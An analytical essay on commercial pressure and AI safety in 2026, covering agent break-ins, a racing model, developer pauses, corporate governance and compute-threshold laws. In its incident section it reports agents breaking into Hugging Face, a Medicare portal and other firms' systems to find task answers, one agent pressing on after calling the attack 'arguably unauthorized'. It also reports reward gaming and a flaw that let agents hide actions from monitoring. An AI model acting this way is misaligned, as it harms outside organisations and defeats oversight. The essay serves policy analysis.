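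Training for software work creates a different need. Programs depend on packages that other people have written, so many tasks are impossible in a sandbox that can't obtain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company turned off internet access for some tasks but still let models install packages through an internal service. That service was connected to the internet, so the sandbox's safety depended on the service's software having no serious flaws.

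Testing also has a commercial purpose, because developers want to know what a model can do before they decide how to sell it and which safeguards it needs. Realistic tests are more informative, and some need a live internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends that security tests have no internet access by default, but allows exceptions.

Governments also have research reasons to give models internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that sells no products, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a security test. In August 2026, it reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. A government tester can therefore create the same danger as a company that needs revenue.

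### The incidents of 2026

Several developers discovered in 2026 that their agents had entered other organisations' computers without permission during training or testing.

| Developer and date | What the agents reached | How it came to light | Why there was a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI's later review of its own records | The task was online research |
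| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face's servers and some private data and code | Hugging Face detected the break-in | Models needed software packages |
| Anthropic, from April | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic's review of old tests | Error in the test set-up |
| Google, May | Systems of three companies | The testing company told Google in July | Error in the test set-up |
| Meta, 2026 | Real systems outside a test | The testing company told Meta in July | Error in the test set-up |

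#### Hugging Face

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, agents looked elsewhere for the answers to the tasks instead of solving them as intended. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into accounts on other services and into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials.

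Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its internal systems three days later. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack.

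One OpenAI team had already seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, and a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue. Outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research later examined what happened, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders therefore depend on OpenAI's account for most of the missed warnings.

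Some agents recognised the problem as it happened. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but that it still wanted the solution. Another hesitated until a different agent messaged it "GO". A person asked to approve the step could have refused at that point. This is evidence against Gwern's view that human checks soon stop being useful.

OpenAI responded with stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access and software that monitors the models' written reasoning. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also began training models to stop when a task is impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during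 it.

The partial connection existed because the research needed software packages. No customer had asked for it, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. But OpenAI would need a similar supply of packages to train a coding agent for sale, so the same weakness could arise in commercial work.

#### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent with fewer safeguards than the public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to another's portal, which publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

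OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs, but it didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for security tips. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, and the government took the portal offline on 15 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that an OpenAI executive agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company hadn't reported it. He said OpenAI had learned to notify people sooner, even with incomplete information.

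OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Its continuing search through old records for past incidents costs more than $500,000 a day, or about 0.4% of its expected average daily spending on computing in 2026.

Of the 2026 incidents, this one most clearly supports premise 4. OpenAI said its models had "attempted to look up answers", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI's research products look up answers online for customers, so the company has a commercial reason to provide a live connection when it trains or tests a model for that work. Press reports disagree about whether this was a training run or an evaluation, and BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* describes it as both. The connection was useful for the same reason in either case.

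The incident also shows that an agent given internet access for reading can use it to act. The agent was asked to research medical spending, but when the Medicare portal refused a request, nothing in its connection stopped it from doing more than reading.

#### The tests run by Irregular

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, had set exercises against fictional companies, but one fictional name matched a real internet address. Some of the test computers also had internet access by mistake, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Irregular considers the resulting breaches involving Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to be one issue, according to Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026). OpenAI's involvement was separate from the Hugging Face attack.

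OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check 141,006 old test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six of them had affected outsiders. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It kept attacking even after recognising that the system was real. In another, Mythos 5 affected 15 outside computers, including one at a security company. An unreleased model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

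The earliest case went unnoticed for about three months, a delay noted in a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything either. Anthropic's pre-release checks on its models had also given no sign of misbehaviour this severe.

Anthropic now uses software that detects and blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. The company has asked outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before each test, watch the runs as they happen, and tell the model exactly which systems it may access. In the original tests, Claude was told it had no internet access, so it had some reason to think the real systems were part of the exercise.

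Google also changed its testing procedures with Irregular. It argued that the cases didn't require public disclosure because Gemini had caused no damage and had stopped by itself, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Google confirmed the cases publicly only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

The developers believed these connections did not exist, so neither commercial nor research need explains them. They are evidence of how hard it is to keep a capable agent in a closed environment, and of how long a mistake can last when nobody is looking for it.

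#### Whether customers' agents are as dangerous

Commercial products have more safeguards than the models in these tests had, because developers remove some protections in security tests to find out what a model can do. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings in the test behind the Hugging Face attack. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. Both companies have an interest in reassuring customers, but products are plausibly safer than models tested without some protections.

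Products also run far more often. If one agent task in a million went seriously wrong and customers ran ten million tasks a day, there would be ten serious failures a day. Many of those agents would have passwords from customers, so they could do damage without breaking in anywhere. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models could gain access to other organisations' systems against a user's wishes.

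Apart from internet access, commercial pressure may also have contributed to the incidents through flawed training environments. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing reinforcement-learning environments faster than it could check them. It stopped changing them for about a month and found problems in more than 10%, including tasks that were broken or rewarded cheating. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems, while Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to its real incidents but has not shown that they did. If they did, cutting every test computer off from the internet would have protected the affected organisations but would not have removed the reason the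 models misbehaved.

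## How money bears on decisions to delay, restrict or stop

Premise 5 implies that a developer that needs revenue will take fewer precautions than it otherwise would. A simple model of a race between developers gives a reason to expect this, and Anthropic and OpenAI made enough safety decisions in 2026 to allow a partial test.

### Why racing developers cut back on safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

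A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e measures how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins safely, and if e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − D. It would go just below that level, because cutting further adds risk for no benefit, so its expected payoff from winning is about s − D. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as:

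s − D ≤ s × (1 − e)

This simplifies to s ≤ D ÷ e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses D ÷ e, or complete safety if D ÷ e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. If e is 0.5 instead, it chooses safety of 0.4 and the risk is 60%. It chooses complete safety only if e is 0.2 or less.

Funders affect the race partly through e, which is higher the less a party gains when a rival builds safe AI. A laboratory's founders might be fairly content with that outcome, since they would live in the world it improved. A funder who owns shares only in that laboratory gets nothing if the rival wins, so the funder's e is 1. A laboratory that depends on such funders will probably come to act as if its own e were closer to 1.

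Funders with stakes in several developers have less to lose from a rival's success. The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026* (2026) lists Amazon among OpenAI's recent backers, and Amazon also has a large stake in Anthropic. If a funder's stake in the rival would be worth half as much as its stake in the leader, its e is 0.5.

Money can also make the race safer. Extra funding for the leader widens its lead, which lets it take more care over safety, though funding for a close rival narrows that lead. High costs keep some teams out, which helps because more teams usually mean more risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average risk of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead, skimping on safety gives less of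 an advantage, and the two-team risk falls to 42%. A race that depends mainly on who has the most chips might therefore be safer than one that depends on who takes the most risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk. In the two-team race with capabilities between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability and 67% if both teams know both. Developers publish test scores partly to attract customers and investors, and those scores give rivals the kind of information that raises the risk in this model.

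The model doesn't account for customers leaving after a failure or courts making a company pay for harm. Suppose a team that causes a disaster loses as much as it would have gained from success, so its payoff is −1 instead of 0. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader could then choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.2. To beat it, the follower would have to accept a 50% chance of disaster, which would make its average payoff zero. But a penalty that large would deter only a company able to pay it.

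The race also has a single winner, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both earn billions of dollars selling similar products. Coming second is therefore worth something to their funders, unless the company in second place can't pay its bills. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would choose alone, but they don't include such agreements in their calculations.

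### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each level would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. It now sets nonbinding goals for its own safety work and publicly grades its progress on them. It separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. It also publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

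When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said that it had introduced the current level of safeguards, ASL-3, alone and "at reasonable costs", but that higher levels might be impossible for one company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that stopping the most capable state-backed hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but slower studies gave ambiguous results.

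Any pledge to pause at a threshold is weaker when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it, because the company's managers have a strong financial reason to decide that the latest model falls just short. A company that has made no pledge can admit the danger more freely, but it can also continue its work anyway.

Anthropic's stated reasons concern competition more than revenue. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but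 is likely enough to prepare for.

The race model supports this argument only if the leader has more than one rival. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of a single follower and e = 1. The leader would choose safety of 0.2 in order to win. If it insisted on complete safety, it would lose, but the follower could win with safety of almost 0.8. If a third team were only 0.05 behind the second, those two would race each other, and the winner's safety would fall to 0.05. Anthropic has several close rivals, so its concern is reasonable.

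A non-profit laboratory that wanted to stay at the frontier could make the same argument, so the withdrawn pledge is only weak evidence that funders' demands reduce safety. Funders make the problem worse because a company that falls behind may be unable to pay its bills. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

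Anthropic has kept some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that its rivals are doing the same. In June 2026 it argued that a worldwide slowdown or short pause should be possible, to give safety work time to catch up, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. But it won't slow frontier development alone. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the only part of Amodei's proposal for slowing down that Anthropic will carry out unilaterally is letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

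### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's accounts, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), reports from The Indian Express and Reuters, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

| Developer and date | What it stopped or delayed | How long |
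|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its reinforcement-learning environments | About a month |
| Anthropic, from April | Most new product features | Until teams met security goals, mostly by early summer |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The first training of a new advanced model | More than a month |
| Anthropic, summer | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks, longer for some |
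| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI, October | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to research, but gave no total. If R&D still takes half of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026, two weeks of R&D computing costs about $1 billion. The two-week pause affected only part of that work, and OpenAI could use the chips for other things, so the wasted computing probably cost much less.

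Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI now requires automated checks on reinforcement learning and on tests in which its more capable models use tools. It estimates that the checks take about 20% as much computing as the work they monitor, so monitoring $1 billion of inference would cost about $200 million.

Anthropic's feature freeze was cheap by comparison. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If each engineer cost $1 million a year and the work lasted three months, the total was about $38 million. The features those engineers didn't build may have been worth much more, but Anthropic's revenue still rose 145% in the second quarter.

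A delay in training can cost far more than the engineers' pay. In the earlier hypothetical example, each month's delay in releasing a better model cost $2 billion in revenue. Anthropic delayed the first training of its new model to improve its defences against theft. It hasn't published a comparable figure for this delay, which may have cost less if the company could shorten a later stage.

These delays are evidence against a strong version of premise 5, in which developers with large bills can't afford to stop anything. But most of the delays affected training, testing or new features while both companies kept selling their existing models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after it announced the two-week pause.

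OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a developer will delay revenue for safety. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the model had failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a planned release in a quarter when its revenue was running nearly 20% below target. However, customers may not want a model that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI may have lost only a few months of sales because it has since launched GPT-6.2.

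Most of the pauses also came after something had gone wrong, whereas premise 5 is partly about whether companies take enough care beforehand. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing that the model was learning to game its rewards, but that spring it still let the production of training environments get ahead of its checks.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the pauses were long enough. OpenAI used the September pause to let teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits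 Times reported that the evaluators hadn't verified this.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, welcomed the August pause. She argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than set the length of a delay in advance. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) warned that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts lasted. It also reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior safety or ethics staff had recently left. Their departures may leave fewer people inside the company to argue for the next delay.

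### OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026

In September Altman gave safety as a reason for not taking OpenAI public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had "a lot of stuff to do", including working out what safety and alignment would require. He called it an "ill-advised moment" to list and said OpenAI felt no pressure to list. He also said that companies couldn't let "incentives for profit" get in the way of reducing the danger.

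OpenAI had other reasons to wait. It was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, which would have made its shares harder to sell. Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI wanted to see first how investors received Anthropic's listing. But Altman's explanation is consistent with an earlier statement. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in June that some of the things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company.

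Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told staff that the $122 billion the company raised in March "gives us flexibility". A company with that much cash can delay a share sale for safety or commercial reasons, while one about to run out has to take whatever money it can get. Outside funding can therefore reduce the pressure to act quickly while it lasts, but it increases the returns the company must eventually earn.

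Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November, two months after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. The listing may be consistent with that call, because the money would help Anthropic get through a slowdown. But the listing also brought in shareholders who had paid a price that only very rapid growth could justify.

### How much developers spend on safety

According to figures Anthropic published for a sample week in July 2026, as reported by The Indian Express, safety accounted for 6% of the computing for AI research and development and 12% of the computing for "AI-driven" research and development. The latter presumably covers research that Anthropic's models carry out.

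In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most about $1.1 billion a month on computing for R&D and internal use. If safety research's 6% share in one week was typical, it accounted for at most about $66 million a month. The estimate is rough because Anthropic chose the week and computing costs don't include researchers' pay.

The share also depends on what counts as safety. Stopping an agent from cheating in its tests makes it less dangerous and a better programmer, so a company could count that work as safety, product development or both. OpenAI's 20% for monitoring isn't comparable with either of Anthropic's figures, because it measures the extra computing needed to watch certain work rather than safety's share of a research budget.

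Anthropic's prospectus doesn't disclose the company's total spending on safety research. It says the returns on that spending are unclear and that safety work competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers.

Promised shares of computing can also be misleading. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to a team researching how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that much.

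Some safeguards reduce sales rather than add to computing costs. Anthropic continues to earn money from customers who break its rules while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would reduce its revenue. Such customers brought in $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over nine months. At $66 million a month, Anthropic would have spent about $594 million on computing for safety research in that time, or about a quarter to a third as much.

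Fable's data-retention problems may be another example of a safeguard driving customers away, if Anthropic kept the data to detect misuse. But thezvi doesn't show that this was the reason or estimate the lost sales, so the evidence is weak.

### Who can overrule investors at OpenAI

A company's legal structure determines whether its leaders may put safety ahead of profit. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders, so nobody could demand a financial return, though its donors could stop giving.

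In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. In the race model, this means acting as if e were 0 once such a rival is near success. OpenAI has never invoked this promise.

In 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, but the non-profit's board controlled it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes in the company, and directors with stakes couldn't vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

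On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had a financial reason to want the company to survive, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

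OpenAI's board had the legal power to ignore investors but couldn't keep the company running without its staff and Microsoft's computers. But the crisis wasn't a clear contest between safety and profit. A law firm that investigated it concluded that Altman was dismissed because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Employees may also have sided with Altman because they thought the board had acted badly.

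In October 2025 OpenAI removed the limits on investors' returns and turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. Under terms agreed with state attorneys general, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.

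These powers are strong on paper, but when OpenAI adopted the structure, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the foundation had little independence from the people it was supposed to supervise. There is no publicly known case of the committee stopping a release against management's wishes. OpenAI presents the summer's pauses as the company's own decisions and doesn't mention the committee. That could mean management acted before the committee had to, or that the committee had little influence.

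### Who can overrule investors at Anthropic

Anthropic divides money and votes among several kinds of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes their rights.

| Who holds the shares | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|
| The public (Class A) | One vote per share | Yes |
| Mainly business partners (Class N) | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| Founders' company (Class F) | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
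| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| Employees other than founders (Class E) | Certain limited matters | No |

Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or choose most of the board. Google and Amazon, which are among Anthropic's largest investors, hold non-voting Class N shares. These arrangements protect the company's leaders from investors who want a faster release, but the leaders also hold ordinary shares, so their wealth still depends on the share price. The founders sold $2.0 billion of their shares in the November listing.

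The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust could replace a majority of the company's directors if they put profit ahead of the mission. The trust has appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but it isn't publicly known to have removed one over safety. Anthropic's account of its 2026 pauses doesn't mention the trust.

The trust may also be weaker than its power over the board suggests. thezvi finds in the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and considers it a good governance body but not one designed for AI safety. It would therefore be most useful when investors press the founders to do something they don't want to do, and less useful if the founders themselves wanted to take a risk for commercial reasons.

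The founders' special voting power begins to wind down once two or fewer founders or their successors remain in the company that holds it, according to The Indian Express. The trust would then matter more, because nobody else would have a guaranteed majority of votes on general matters.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives them a legal defence if they delay a profitable model for safety reasons. The public has little power to force a delay, however, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty. For a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. An investor who cares about safety could therefore sue, but someone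 the company has harmed couldn't sue on that ground without owning shares.

These structures can stop investors from voting down a pause, but they can't cancel what Anthropic owes its suppliers or make investors provide more money. If Anthropic ran short of cash during a long pause, new funders could set conditions that existing shareholders have no power to impose. That risk is small while the company has most of a year's revenue or more in the bank, and larger towards the end of the decade.

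Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, so employees can also influence these decisions, in either direction. Their shares give them a reason to favour growth, as in OpenAI's 2023 crisis. But according to The Indian Express, two researchers left Anthropic in 2026 because they thought AI was dangerous. Many Anthropic employees also signed a letter calling for developers to coordinate on the pace of progress.

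### Whether safety pays

Amodei claims that businesses want models they can control and understand, which could resolve the conflict between safety and profit. If customers pay more for dependable systems, a developer can take precautions without disappointing its investors. In the race model, safety would then no longer put a team at a disadvantage.

Some evidence supports this. An agent that passes a test by cheating is no use to a company that wants working software, so Anthropic's repairs to its training environments should help sales as well as safety. Better protection against theft also stops a rival from copying an expensive model. Anthropic, which has made safety central to its reputation, overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in 2026, although its customers may have chosen it mainly because its models write good code.

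The argument is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. If an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance per task of doing $10,000 of damage to its user's records, a safeguard that prevents this is worth $10 per task to the user. If the agent instead has a one-in-100,000 chance of doing $1 million of damage to a stranger, the expected harm is the same, but the user has no reason to pay for the safeguard unless they would be liable.

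The incidents of 2026 mostly harmed outsiders, and customers didn't visibly punish the developers. In the third quarter, when both companies' break-ins became public, revenue rose by about 50% at OpenAI and 45% at Anthropic. Anthropic had been growing much faster, but unpopular models and stronger competition probably explain much of the slowdown. Some customers may have spent less because of the incidents, even if the totals don't clearly show it.

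The comparison is only a partial test, because the break-ins involved models in training or testing, and customers could reasonably expect the products they used to be safer. Both leading developers also had incidents at about the same time, so customers had few obviously safer alternatives. Customers would have a much stronger reason to switch if a commercial agent destroyed its own user's data while a rival's agent did the same work reliably.

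## Whether high costs make outside oversight easier or harder

Customers have little reason to punish a developer for harming strangers, so most of the oversight has to come from governments. The high cost of frontier AI may make their job easier, because few companies can afford to build it and their data centres are hard to hide. It may also make the job harder, because those companies can afford lobbyists and have become important to the economy.

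### Computing power as a point of regulation

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that chips give governments an unusually good way to regulate AI. Chips are physical objects, so they can't be copied the way datasets and algorithms can. Thousands of them together need large buildings and a lot of electricity, which makes them easy to find. Regulators can count them, and suppliers can refuse to sell them. They also come from very few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips are made in Taiwan, mainly by TSMC. This concentration helps regulators, although Anthropic's prospectus lists it as a risk, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

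The paper describes three uses for this power. Governments could learn who is building what, for example by making cloud companies report very large training runs. They could steer chips towards some users and away from others, as US export controls do. They could also enforce rules by cutting off a developer's access to computing if it broke them. Five of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which such rules would cover. The paper also warns that these powers could invade privacy and concentrate control in a few hands, and recommends leaving small-scale computing alone.

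The claim that large sites can be found has held up well. Epoch AI tracks the biggest data centres using satellite images and building permits, and a government can also demand documents. Keeping chips from particular buyers has been harder. Democrats in Congress are investigating the Commerce Department's approval of chip sales to China, amid reports that the department paused an inquiry into suspected smuggling, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026).

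A satellite image doesn't show what a data center's chips are computing. Anthropic moves computing capacity between research and serving customers, so an inspector who found one of its sites still wouldn't know whether it was training a new model. A government needs records from the developer or its cloud provider to find out.

Later papers have mostly questioned whether the amount of compute is a good guide to danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed limits "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing legal thresholds count only training compute, although a developer can also make a model more capable by having it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. In the paper's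 illustrative example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that uses more compute when it is run. Reasoning models have already shown that using more compute at that stage can improve capability.

### What the laws require

Three of the main laws on frontier AI use training compute to decide which developers they cover.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Largest fine |
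|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million of yearly revenue | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents within 15 days. Larger companies also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
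| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million of yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The EU and California laws already apply, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* also lists Illinois, Colorado and Texas among the states whose AI laws set the standard companies must meet.

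President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also used 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither number is special. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what a regulator can measure, since most risks increase gradually.

### Testing the thresholds

At the rent and utilisation in the earlier worked example, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $16 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million. Companies much smaller than OpenAI can therefore afford a run at the lower threshold. The estimates below use the parameter and token counts given earlier, except the one for GPT-4.5, which uses Epoch AI's assumptions about its chips and training time, with utilisation of 15% to 35%.

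| Model | Estimated training compute | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | about 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | just under 10²⁵ | Borderline | No |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Probably |

The EU counts the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as for pre-training, which could easily put V4-Pro over the EU threshold. All four open-weight models fall below California's threshold.

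California's law is also poorly suited to a company that spends most of its compute on experiments. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on R&D compute, including $100 million on one final training run. That run would use about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU's rules would cover the model but California's law wouldn't. If OpenAI has already trained a model above California's threshold, the law still covers the company. But the duty to publish a report applies only to new models above the threshold, and a model like GPT-5, which very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, might fall below it.

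A fixed compute threshold will cover smaller companies as hardware improves, but it will also miss increasingly capable models as training methods improve. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP will cost about $48 million in three years. Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and the roughly tenfold saving in pre-training from the new post-training methods equals the gap between California's threshold and the EU's.

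Followers that use distillation are the hardest to catch, because they benefit from training compute that others paid for. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. A distilled model that cost as much as DeepSeek reported for V3 would barely have qualified.

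Revenue is easy to check, and creative accounting for training runs doesn't affect it. But oversight based on revenue would miss a company with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 and planned to release no product until it had built superintelligence.

| Trigger | Company spending mostly on experiments | Cheap follower | Company with nothing on sale |
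|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Caught only if one run is large enough | Often missed | Caught only if one run is large enough |
| Revenue | Caught once its sales grow | Usually missed | Missed |
| Yearly R&D compute spending | Caught | Depends on the threshold | Caught |
| Tests of what the model can do | Caught if somebody tests the model | Caught if somebody tests the model | Caught if somebody tests internal models |

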